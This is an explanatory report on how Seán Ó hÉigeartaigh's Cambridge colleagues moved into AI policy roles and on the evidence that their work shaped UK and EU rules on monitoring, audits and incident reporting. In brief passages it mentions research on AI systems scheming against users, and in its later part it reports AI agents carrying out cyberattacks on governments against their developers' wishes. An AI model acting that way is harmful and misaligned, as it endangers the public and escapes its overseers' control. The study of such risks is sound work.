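# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's Cambridge colleagues and their influence on AI governance

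## The two Cambridge centres and the people who worked there

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on the risks and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. He helped build two research centres at Cambridge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats that could end or permanently cripple civilisation. Its sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), studies the opportunities and challenges of AI. He also directs the centres' shared programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR).

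Several of Ó hÉigeartaigh's Cambridge colleagues later took jobs more directly involved in AI policy. Jess Whittlestone moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks. Shahar Avin went on secondment to the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Haydn Belfield moved to an AI company. Ó hÉigeartaigh may have influenced government and industry through these colleagues, but having worked in the same place is weak evidence of that. To judge his influence, it helps to know first who worked for whom, on what and when.

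### Ó hÉigeartaigh's career

Ó hÉigeartaigh trained as a biologist and took a doctorate in genome evolution at Trinity College Dublin, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. In 2011 he joined the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's long-term future, where much of his work was organising. He managed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology until 2014. He also set up a partnership with the reinsurance industry to model catastrophic risks, according to his profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

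The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded CSER in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its founding executive director and set it up with them between 2013 and 2015. He led its main research projects from 2015 to 2020 and was its acting director from 2021 to 2023. According to *Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a biography on the OECD's AI site, he secured the centre's funding and recruited its research team in the early years. People tend to write such biographies themselves, so the claim deserves some caution, though it fits his job as executive director.

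Ó hÉigeartaigh's jobs at Oxford and Cambridge overlapped, since he led programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until 2015. That year he helped to start a joint Strategic AI Research Centre for the two universities, and in 2015–16 he helped to develop CFI, a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. His main titles are now at CFI, where he is an associate director and programme director. He is also a research affiliate at CSER. He has advised the OECD, the United Nations and British ministers, and he leads projects with AI researchers in China.

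### What CSER, CFI and AI:FAR do

AI is only one of the hazards CSER studies. Its staff have also published on climate change, pandemics, food supply and the collapse of societies. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, an article based on a podcast interview, divides work on such risks into finding the most likely ones, working out what would reduce them, and putting that into practice. CSER does the first two and argues for the third. For an engineered pandemic, for instance, researchers would first ask whether a man-made virus could wipe out humanity, then ask which regulators or research moratoria could prevent it, and then try to persuade governments to act.

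CFI focuses more narrowly on AI than CSER does, but it studies a wider range of questions about it. Its staff range from computer scientists to philosophers, and they study machine consciousness and the politics of AI as well as its dangers.

AI:FAR (AI: Futures and Responsibility) combines CFI's focus on AI with CSER's concern with extreme or lasting consequences. The aims listed on its website are to understand how AI might have such consequences, to find measures that would help across many possible futures, and to get partners in government and industry to carry them out. The programme is unusual for an academic body in counting policy change among its aims. CFI's *AI: Futures and responsibility* page divides the research into foresight, governance and ethics, safety and security, and the global politics of AI. Belfield and Kerry McInerney co-chair the global politics project, which also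 belongs to a second CFI programme.

In November 2023 the university launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity as the home of CSER, CFI and a third centre, for human-inspired AI, according to the institute's *About* page. All this overlap makes influence harder to trace. Belfield held a job at CSER, a fellowship at CFI and a role in AI:FAR at the same time, so his papers can be credited to any of them.

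### Colleagues and their later posts

Employers' own pages confirm the latest posts of four former colleagues. Jess Whittlestone is at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (*Dr Jess Whittlestone*, which is undated and may be out of date), Matthijs Maas is at the Institute for Law & AI (*Dr Matthijs M. Maas*), and Elizabeth Seger is at the Tony Blair Institute (*Elizabeth Seger*). Charlotte Stix is on the team page of Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI systems scheme against their users. The source for SJ Beard is a self-description, the Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, reported Henry Shevlin's appointment in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. Shahar Avin's current position is less clear. He went to AISI on secondment in 2024, keeping his university post, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's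 *Shahar Avin* still gave his Cambridge title in 2026.

| Colleague | Role and years at Cambridge | Formal relation to Ó hÉigeartaigh | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | Senior Research Fellow, 2018–2021; Deputy Director of AI:FAR | Deputy in the programme he directs; co-author | Head of AI Policy, CLTR |
| Shahar Avin | Researcher at CSER, on its staff list in 2026 | On the staff of the centre he ran; co-author | Assistant Research Professor, CSER; AISI secondment from 2024 |
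| Haydn Belfield | Research Associate and Academic Project Manager, CSER, from January 2017 | On the staff of the centre he ran; co-author | Post at an AI company; CFI also lists him as Research Fellow |
| SJ Beard | Researcher, then Academic Programme Manager, CSER, for about ten years | On the staff of the centre he ran; co-author | Research Affiliate, Institute for Technology and Humanity; senior fellow, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute |
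| Matthijs Maas | Research Associate, CSER | Member of the AI:FAR team; co-author | Senior Research Fellow, Institute for Law & AI |
| Elizabeth Seger | Doctoral student; AI:FAR affiliate (2023) | Affiliate of his programme; co-author | Senior Policy Advisor, Tony Blair Institute |
| Charlotte Stix | Researcher, CFI, around 2018–2019 | Researcher at the centre he helped to develop; co-author | Chief Governance Officer, Apollo Research |
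| Henry Shevlin | At Cambridge since 2017; Associate Director, CFI | Fellow associate director; co-author | Philosopher, Google DeepMind, from May 2026; part-time at CFI |

Shevlin's new job is only partly about governance. He will work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). Stix's post is about governance, as was some of her work at Cambridge. She published her 2019 survey of the European Union's AI ecosystem under her CFI affiliation. Her direct tie to Ó hÉigeartaigh is weaker, since the paper they co-wrote has dozens of other authors.

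### Colleagues or mentees?

The younger researchers who worked under Ó hÉigeartaigh and then rose were not his doctoral students, as the word "mentee" would usually suggest in a university. Tim Lewens and Stephen John supervised Avin's thesis, which, according to CSER, was about how public bodies should allocate research money. Whittlestone took her doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick, Maas his in law at Copenhagen, and Beard theirs in philosophy at the London School of Economics. Belfield's doctoral study at Oxford is on why some arms control regimes succeed and others fail, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*. Seger took her doctorate at Cambridge, in the philosophy of science and technology.

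The best evidence of informal mentoring would be testimony from the people who received it, but there is little. In *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate*, an interview on CSER's website, Beard describes the path to Cambridge at some length and does not mention Ó hÉigeartaigh. TIME's 2023 profile of Whittlestone does not mention him either. These omissions prove little, since a short magazine profile has no particular reason to name a former boss, but nobody can cite these colleagues as saying that he made their careers.

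Ó hÉigeartaigh's ties to these colleagues on record are those of a manager, a programme director and a co-author. These ties are substantial, because a director who recruits a team and chooses its projects shapes what its members work on. But "mentee" also implies that he influenced their ideas, and a deputy director such as Whittlestone could as easily have influenced his.

### SJ Beard and the study of existential risk

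Beard, whose older papers carry the name Simon Beard, came to the subject through moral philosophy. Their doctorate was on population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people, and on Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who did most to open up the field. Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would prevent everything that would have come after. Beard then took a research post in population ethics at the Future of Humanity Institute, and applied to CSER almost immediately.

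If Parfit was right, even a small probability of extinction matters a great deal, so somebody has to estimate it. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to count. A calculation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which Hear This Idea retells, illustrates how people in this field arrive at numbers. Beckstead assumes at least a 1 per cent chance that humanity survives for another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance that it goes on to survive for 100 trillion. The expected length of the human future is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion years. This result depends on the two guessed probabilities, and replacing either with one in ten thousand lowers it to 100 million years.

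Beard's main methodological work is about guesses of this kind. With Thomas Rowe and James Fox, Beard reviewed how researchers had quantified existential hazards, using methods that ranged from extrapolation to polling experts. They concluded in the journal *Futures* in 2020 that no single method is best for every purpose, and that people in the field often keep quoting figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. They followed this with a peer-reviewed reply to a commentary, listed in CSER's *SJ Beard*. Beard also took part in a study of how food supply problems could lead to civil unrest in Britain. The study used structured expert elicitation, in which a panel of specialists gives judgements using a fixed procedure.

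Beard's books are broader. *Double Debt Disaster*, with Julius Weitzdörfer, treats injustice as an obstacle to recovery from very large disasters. Beard also co-edited two introductions to the field, *The Era of Global Risk* and, with Tom Hobson, *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). *Existential Hope* came out in 2025. In *Book review*, written for the Church Times, Cherry (2025) described it as an account of how humanity got into this position and a case for facing it with courage, curiosity and compassion, more than an analysis of particular dangers. One of its twelve chapters is titled "Thinking Machines".

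Beard's clearest link to government is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British MPs and peers with no power to make law. Beard helped to establish the group and later advised it. Beard also co-wrote a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, teaches AI strategy with the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and holds the Microsoft fellowship. This work involves AI, but Beard has not had an AI governance role like Whittlestone's or Avin's. Beard studies existential risk more broadly, including climate change and the breakdown of ecosystems as well as AI.

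### Four kinds of evidence for influence

Influence is documented when a record shows it, rather than when an observer infers it from similar views. The relevant records for this group cover employment, joint authorship, citation in policy documents, and the adoption of a measure that someone in the group had proposed.

Employment records can show who worked together and who was in charge, but not whether ideas passed between them. A centre for existential risk also attracts people who already worry about it. Neither Beard nor Belfield needed Ó hÉigeartaigh to introduce them to the subject. Beard came to CSER from the Future of Humanity Institute. Belfield had previously worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Project and been the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that counts extreme risks among its main causes.

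Joint authorship at least provides a dated text, but it shows less when the author list is long. The report on malicious use has 26 authors, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin, Beard and Belfield, but also Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and did not come from the Cambridge group. *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2020) has more than fifty. Avin and Belfield were among its lead authors, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's name comes well down the list, so the paper is much better evidence of their contribution than of his. The group's response to the European Commission's consultation on AI is more useful evidence because four of its five authors are Ó hÉigeartaigh, Belfield, Maas and Whittlestone.

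A citation in a policy document shows that officials knew of a work and thought it worth naming, but they may have cited it for a definition or to support a decision they had already made. It is just as easy to underestimate influence by relying on citations, because much advice is given in conversation and seldom cited. TIME reported in 2023, for example, that Whittlestone spent much of her time advising British officials.

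Adoption of a proposal comes closest to what people usually mean by influence, and it is the hardest to establish. The proposal has to come before the measure and resemble it in some specific way, and it matters how many others were asking for the same thing. If ten organisations call for an AI incident database and a government then sets one up, no single one of them can take the credit. The case is stronger when officials name the proposal as their source. A job in the institution that carries out the measure also helps, but it shows something slightly different. CSER's 2024 announcement that Avin would lead AISI's new grant programme on systemic AI safety was firm evidence that he would help to run the programme, but no evidence that the idea for it came from Cambridge.

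## Jess Whittlestone and the link between present-day and long-term AI concerns

In January 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave, who then ran CFI, published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment about a split among people who study AI's effects. Some worked on near-term concerns, the harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as algorithmic bias and loss of privacy. Others worked on long-term concerns, which are less certain, such as the danger from systems with broad superhuman abilities. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to see the two as disconnected. Whittlestone, their colleague at CFI, reworked the idea a year later and then took it into policy work.

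### Why each side should care about the other's work

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people who worry about the long term should look at today's issues because the research directions, policies and collaborations taking shape now could significantly affect later outcomes. They also argued that people who work on today's harms could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term. The first argument depends on the assumption that governments seldom regulate a new technology from scratch and mostly extend the laws, agencies and skills they already have.

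Suppose, for example, that a government addresses a present harm by requiring companies to test face recognition software before they sell it and to report the error rates for different groups of people. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, describe a 2018 project, Gender Shades, which found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others worked less well for some genders and skin types. A year later the American standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant disparities. To enforce the rule, the government must hire people who can test AI, choose measures, get the power to demand results, and test again whenever a company updates its product. If the government is worried ten years later about a general-purpose model that can break into computer networks, it will need the same staff and powers.

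The test itself carries over much less well. A set of photographs cannot show whether a model would help with a cyberattack, and a law that applies only when a company sells a product for a particular use would miss a dangerous model the company was still running internally. So the argument supports some near-term rules more than others. Someone who cares mainly about the long term could accept the argument and still see no reason to back a rule that creates no lasting skills or powers.

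### Four distinctions instead of one

Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that the split did damage, but they thought the words "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the cause. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they collected definitions from the literature and found that writers often used different criteria for the two terms, for instance defining near-term issues by when they arise and long-term ones by how advanced the AI is. One example came from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had described near-term issues as "immediate" and long-term ones as "less certain", which mixes timing with confidence. Whittlestone was correcting a senior colleague in print, which suggests an exchange of ideas more than a mentor passing his on.

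Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the two terms with four dimensions, each a matter of degree. They asked, for example, whether injustices from today's algorithms could have long-lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. That question would fall on their dimensions roughly as follows.

| Dimension | What varies | Where the question sits |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether research concerns today's AI or much more advanced systems | Today's AI |
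| Impacts | Whether it concerns immediate effects or those far in the future | Far in the future |
| Certainty | Whether the effects are well understood or speculative | In between: the bias is well documented, its permanence is a guess |
| Extremity | Whether it covers effects of every size or mainly very large ones | Towards the large end, if whole groups stay disadvantaged |

Under the old labels, the question is near-term because of the technology and long-term because of the effect, so each camp could leave it to the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this was happening. They placed most of their own work in the same area, the medium- to long-term effects of fairly near-term AI, because others had neglected it.

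Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought that the labels made people talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and had any chance of success. They acknowledged that clearer terms would not end such disputes, since someone who thinks that society owes most to its worst-off members will choose different research from someone who wants to prevent the largest disasters.

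A related Cambridge text, the undated *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, proposes studying the period 5 to 15 years ahead. The reason is the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot foresee a technology's effects early on and cannot easily change them once they are clear. Research on that middle period might identify effects that are visible in current trends but not yet entrenched.

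### Agreement without shared reasons

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that each side would come to see the value of the other's work. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a more modest aim, which they took from constitutional law: the "incompletely theorized agreement". People in such an agreement support the same measure for different reasons, without having to agree on the reasons. This suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Governments with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

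Stix and Maas give rules against AI-generated disinformation as one example. A campaigner might want such rules because false videos already hurt people and distort elections, while a researcher on extreme risks might worry that a society that cannot agree on facts will respond badly to a later emergency. They can still draft the same bill together. Stix and Maas thought that without such cooperation, officials would come to treat the field as a set of rival interest groups. They pointed to nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between experts in 2003 may have weakened the whole field's influence.

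They acknowledged weaknesses in the approach. An agreement of this kind can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also be set at the wrong level of detail. Both sides will readily sign a statement that developers should build AI responsibly, which commits no one to anything, but they would have to find out whether they agree if they were negotiating a certification scheme with named safety tests.

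It is doubtful how far this was the Cambridge group's idea. Maas wrote most of the paper as a doctoral student in Copenhagen and was at CSER only for the final re-editing. But the paper says it takes up Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's call to bridge the two sets of concerns, so their influence on it is documented.

### From Cambridge to CLTR

According to CFI's *Jess Whittlestone*, she had already advised government departments on data and evaluation methods for the Behavioural Insights Team. She came to Cambridge in 2018, began working on AI policy that year, and later became deputy director of AI:FAR.

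In March 2022 she became CLTR's head of AI policy, one of its first two hires beyond the founding team. CLTR said in its announcement that she would lead work to develop and advocate for its AI recommendations, and that she had already advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Office for AI, the government unit responsible for AI policy. *Jess Whittlestone*, a profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the same title but is also undated.

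CSER and CLTR already had ties when Whittlestone moved from one to the other. CLTR's chief executive, Angus Mercer, and its director, Sophie Dannreuther, were research affiliates of CSER, and Whittlestone had written for the think tank while still on CSER's staff.

### What she and her co-authors asked of government

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) set out what Britain should do about extreme risks after Covid-19. Belfield was one of the report's eleven authors, as was Whittlestone, who wrote the AI chapter with Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. The three applied the bridging idea by including both present-day discrimination and future human-level AI in one account of extreme risk, arguing that wide use of existing systems could lock in old patterns of discrimination or concentrate power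 in a few companies and states.

The chapter made five requests:

- a government capacity to track and anticipate AI progress, at £600,000 a year;
- a scheme to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, at £1.5 million a year;
- a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, and to promote that norm abroad;
- stress-testing of computer and AI systems throughout their lifetime, at £200,000 a year;
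- a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons at the Ministry of Defence, whose existing one was so demanding that no system under development could meet it.

The government later made commitments that partly match at least two of these. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, three months after the report, it promised to monitor AI progress in a more precise and timely way. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised that humans would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. This is weaker than the commitment Whittlestone and her co-authors wanted, because it allows AI into those systems.

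Whittlestone developed the proposal on monitoring furthest, in an August 2021 paper with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time so that officials notice changes. They wanted governments to monitor systems already in use for bias, unreliability and other harms, and the research literature for signs of what was coming. For instance, a government that saw attacking software improve much faster than defensive software could fund defence before the attacks arrived. They wanted most of this expertise inside government. They predicted that otherwise companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests, and surprised officials would make hurried laws.

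Britain has since built part of this through AISI, which employs technical staff to test advanced models. But Whittlestone and Clark intended governments to examine products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' systems, whereas AISI tests some models before release by arrangement with their developers. Their plan was also much wider, with pilot projects on who is missing from AI datasets and on recording cases of harm across the country. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for further monitoring, urging governments to require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

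In August 2023, three months before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a briefing paper for policymakers. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors included Whittlestone and Avin, sorted risks by the stage at which they arise: design and testing, first use, or long-term spread through society. This put near-term and long-term risks in one framework without ranking them. The paper recommended more reporting by developers to regulators, systematic analysis of incidents, and assessment of advanced systems before release and monitoring afterwards. It also recommended that the government rule out autonomous agents in critical infrastructure and explore licensing, registration and liability, and that people already harmed by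 AI have a voice in policy, including at the summit.

Two papers that year dealt more narrowly with the most capable models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed testing whether a model could do serious damage, for example through cyberattacks or manipulation, and whether it is inclined to. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called on governments to set safety standards for such models, require developers to register and report, and ensure that they comply. Whittlestone was fifth of 21 authors on the first paper, which Avin also co-wrote, and one of six lead authors on the second. Both papers had co-authors from AI companies, which is in slight tension with her hope, reported by TIME that year, of taking extreme risks seriously while staying free of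 the industry's conflicts of interest.

In October 2023 the government adopted the testing, but only as part of a set of voluntary practices for companies, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which also included information sharing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists that document next to *Frontier AI Regulation* as an overview of similar requirements, which shows how closely the two overlapped but not whether either influenced the other. By 2026 there was still no British law framed specifically for the most capable models, as the lawyer John Buyers told Breese (2026) in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*.

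The two papers cannot have started the government's interest in testing either, because ministers announced AISI's forerunner, a taskforce with £100 million, in April 2023, before either paper appeared. The papers may well have shaped what AISI's staff did, because some of the same people were involved. Leung, a co-author of both, became the institute's chief technology officer and, according to TechRound, an adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer. But Leung came through Oxford and OpenAI, so this is evidence of a wider circle of researchers that included Cambridge.

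### Signs of uptake, and the renaming of AISI

Britain's 2021 AI strategy treated both kinds of concern together, as one would expect if the bridging idea had reached government. It dealt with fairness and data protection, and it also said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose aims differ from those of humans. Whittlestone plausibly had some influence on the strategy. She had advised the Office for AI, *Future Proof* had named the forthcoming strategy as a place to address extreme risks, and the strategy's promise on monitoring closely matches the first request in *Future Proof*'s AI chapter. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it falls short of documented influence, because researchers at Oxford and elsewhere had been urging governments to take the same risk seriously for years.

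The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed in November 2023, also covers both present-day and long-term concerns. The signatories listed bias, privacy and fairness among the matters to address and warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, though their plans for joint work dealt mostly with the latter. Whittlestone had encouraged British officials to involve experts on AI ethics in the summit, according to TIME. But so many governments negotiated the declaration that its breadth may owe more to diplomacy than to anyone's theory. The link to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is firmer but modest. CLTR is among more than two dozen civil society organisations that reviewed it, as are the Alan Turing Institute and Maas's employer, the Institute for Law & AI. Reviewers can comment, but the writers decide whether and how to use the comments.

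The clearest evidence against uptake came in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit separates bias from security, the kind of division Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued against, although it does not simply favour long-term risks, since some of the dangers it covers are near-term. It also exposes a gap in their argument, because skills that a government builds for one kind of risk can serve for another only if ministers let officials use them that way. Here ministers had a body able to test AI and chose not to have it focus on bias.

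### Does attention to future risks crowd out present harms?

Critics had long said that concern about long-term AI risks distracts from present-day problems. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, called worries about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", a line that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote. The dispute became angrier in 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) name Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker among the many experts who attacked them. The critics' complaint is partly practical, since officials' time, research money and space in a legislative programme are limited.

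Whittlestone replied in her 2023 interview with TIME that the two kinds of risk have many solutions in common, such as oversight, accountability and more scrutiny of technology companies, though she accepted that there are sometimes trade-offs. Although she had worked mostly on extreme risks, she also partly agreed with the critics. She was "almost worrying" that attention to extreme risks had gone too far, and thought British policy was neglecting inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. Her argument is convincing for measures that address both kinds of risk, such as incident reporting. It is less convincing for budgets and remits, where somebody has to choose, and AISI's new remit came close to confirming her worry. Her own think tank, CLTR, has continued to address both. A March 2026 copy of its AI page on Longterm Wiki lists "chronic and societal" risks among its priorities,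 alongside a February 2026 report on loss of control.

By 2026 fewer critics rejected long-term risk outright. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is typical of the milder position. The campaign group takes such risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need governing. Events have also made part of the old objection out of date. Breese reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In 2019, an AI system acting against its developer's wishes was a speculative worry. It has since moved much closer to the certain end of Prunkl and Whittlestone's scale, even if human extinction has not.

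The argument in Britain is now largely about what a law should cover first. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm, a division that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called a mistake seven years earlier. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) documented present harms, including sexualised deepfakes and prisoner profiling that harms ethnic minorities most. The committee found that the government had concentrated on growth and acted on risk mainly where national security was involved.

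On liability, though, the two sides are close to the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas had in mind. The committee wants responsibility to rest with the companies that create AI systems, because they can now pass it on to weaker customers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, similarly told Breese that only the developers and deployers could have changed the outcome of the summer's cyberattacks. People who fear biased profiling and people who fear rogue agents could support a single clause on liability. That clause would still need a bill, and in the autumn of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

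## Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield: from research reports to government and industry

AI safety rules do little good if nobody can check what companies have done. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield worked on this problem at CSER for years, mostly in reports with many co-authors, before Avin went to AISI and Belfield to an AI company. The reports progressed from a broad survey of threats in 2018 to a detailed account by 2024 of how governments could regulate AI through computer chips.

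### The joint reports and who signed them

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how people might use AI to do deliberate harm within about five years. One example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster uses personal details to make a message believable. Finding those details takes work, so fraudsters had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. AI that does the research and writing lets them send many convincing ones. The report made similar arguments about drones and propaganda.

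"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) recommended that officials work closely with technical researchers, that researchers let the risk of misuse affect what they study, that the field borrow methods from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of experts join the discussion. This advice is hard to dispute, but it is too general for anyone to tell later whether a government adopted it. The report's ideas for further research were more specific, and included checking some papers for risk before publication, monitoring hardware, and offering AI as an online service without giving customers the technical details. Companies now usually sell their most capable models as online services, but the report deserves little of the credit, because the practice was already emerging in 2018 and also protects trade secrets.

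*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) shifts the focus from threats to how developers could give outsiders evidence that they are behaving responsibly. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) is a shorter, updated version of that report, published in *Science*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) covers the role of computing hardware in AI governance. The table shows each Cambridge researcher's position in the author lists.

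| Work | Authors | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Avin | Belfield | Beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (2018) | 26 | 16th | 2nd | 18th | 17th |
| Brundage and colleagues (2020) | 59 | 42nd | Joint lead | Joint lead | Not an author |
| Avin and colleagues (2021) | 12 | Not an author | Lead | Joint second | Not an author |
| Sastry and colleagues (2024) | 19 | Not an author | 16th | 3rd | Not an author |

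Except in the 2021 article, author order roughly reflects how much each person contributed, so the ideas seem to come much more from Avin and Belfield than from Ó hÉigeartaigh. People outside Cambridge also contributed a lot. Miles Brundage, who moved from Oxford to OpenAI in these years, co-wrote all four works and was first author of two.

### From principles to claims that outsiders can check

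By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, according to a study that Avin and colleagues cite. A principle such as "our systems will be fair" is hard to enforce because almost nothing a company does clearly breaks it. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that people can test against evidence and could find to be false. A company might claim, for instance, that its hiring software's error rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points on a named test. An outsider with access to the software could then check whether that was true.

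The 2020 report compared this with air travel. Passengers trust aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because manufacturers advertise their concern for safety. The report's ten recommendations covered institutions, software and hardware. Two of the institutional ones, outside audits and incident sharing, have since made some progress.

An outside audit covers information that a company cannot publish, such as users' private data. The auditor examines this information and then either vouches for the company's claim or releases a summary that reveals nothing confidential. This works only if the company has kept standard records of how it built and tested the system. Avin and colleagues added that the public must have reason to trust the auditor, and that a failed audit must have real consequences. They also thought that outside auditors would avoid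 some of the competition-law problems that arise when rival companies share information directly, a subject on which Belfield had co-written a law article.

Such audits existed in 2026, but on the companies' terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. The arrangement is close to the one Avin and colleagues described. The large difference is that Anthropic had agreed to it voluntarily, so a bad result would not in itself have brought a penalty.

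Anthropic has since promised more, saying in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to host evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them verify safety practices and report incidents. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists auditing and such embedded evaluators among the principles that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed for legislation. Amodei signed the 2018 report, but its main recommendations did not include outside audits. The 2020 report has a stronger link to embedded evaluation through METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who co-wrote it while at OpenAI, but that link is not through Cambridge.

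Avin and colleagues describe incident sharing as a collective action problem. Suppose that each of two companies gains 5 points from reading about the other's failures and loses 3 points in reputation by reporting its own. If both report, each gains 2 points overall. But whatever the other does, each company is 3 points better off keeping quiet, so neither reports and neither gains anything. A legal duty to report would leave both 2 points ahead. Until such a duty existed, Avin and colleagues suggested anonymous reports to a trusted third party, which would reduce the loss of reputation. In this example, though, a company would still do better by staying silent unless the loss fell to zero.

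The law has moved further on incidents than on audits. Avin and colleagues noted in 2021 that the European Commission's draft AI Act included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors. The final Act, adopted in 2024, kept something of each:

- **Records:** high-risk systems must log events automatically.
- **Incidents:** providers of such systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report theirs to the Commission's AI Office.
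- **Outside checks:** providers can assess most high-risk systems themselves. The Act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed one.

The Cambridge reports probably did not cause any of this. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, eight months before the *Science* article. The 2020 report did come before the draft, but European medical device law, which already relied on outside certifiers and incident reports, is a likelier model. The group had also answered the Commission's consultation on AI, but so had more than a thousand others.

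### Governing AI through its chips

The 2018 report had raised the question of when it might be feasible to monitor AI hardware, and the 2020 report had recommended that companies measure a project's computing power in detail. Sastry and colleagues, with Belfield among the lead authors, developed these ideas into a general case for compute governance, which means steering AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. They argued that four properties make chips easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people.

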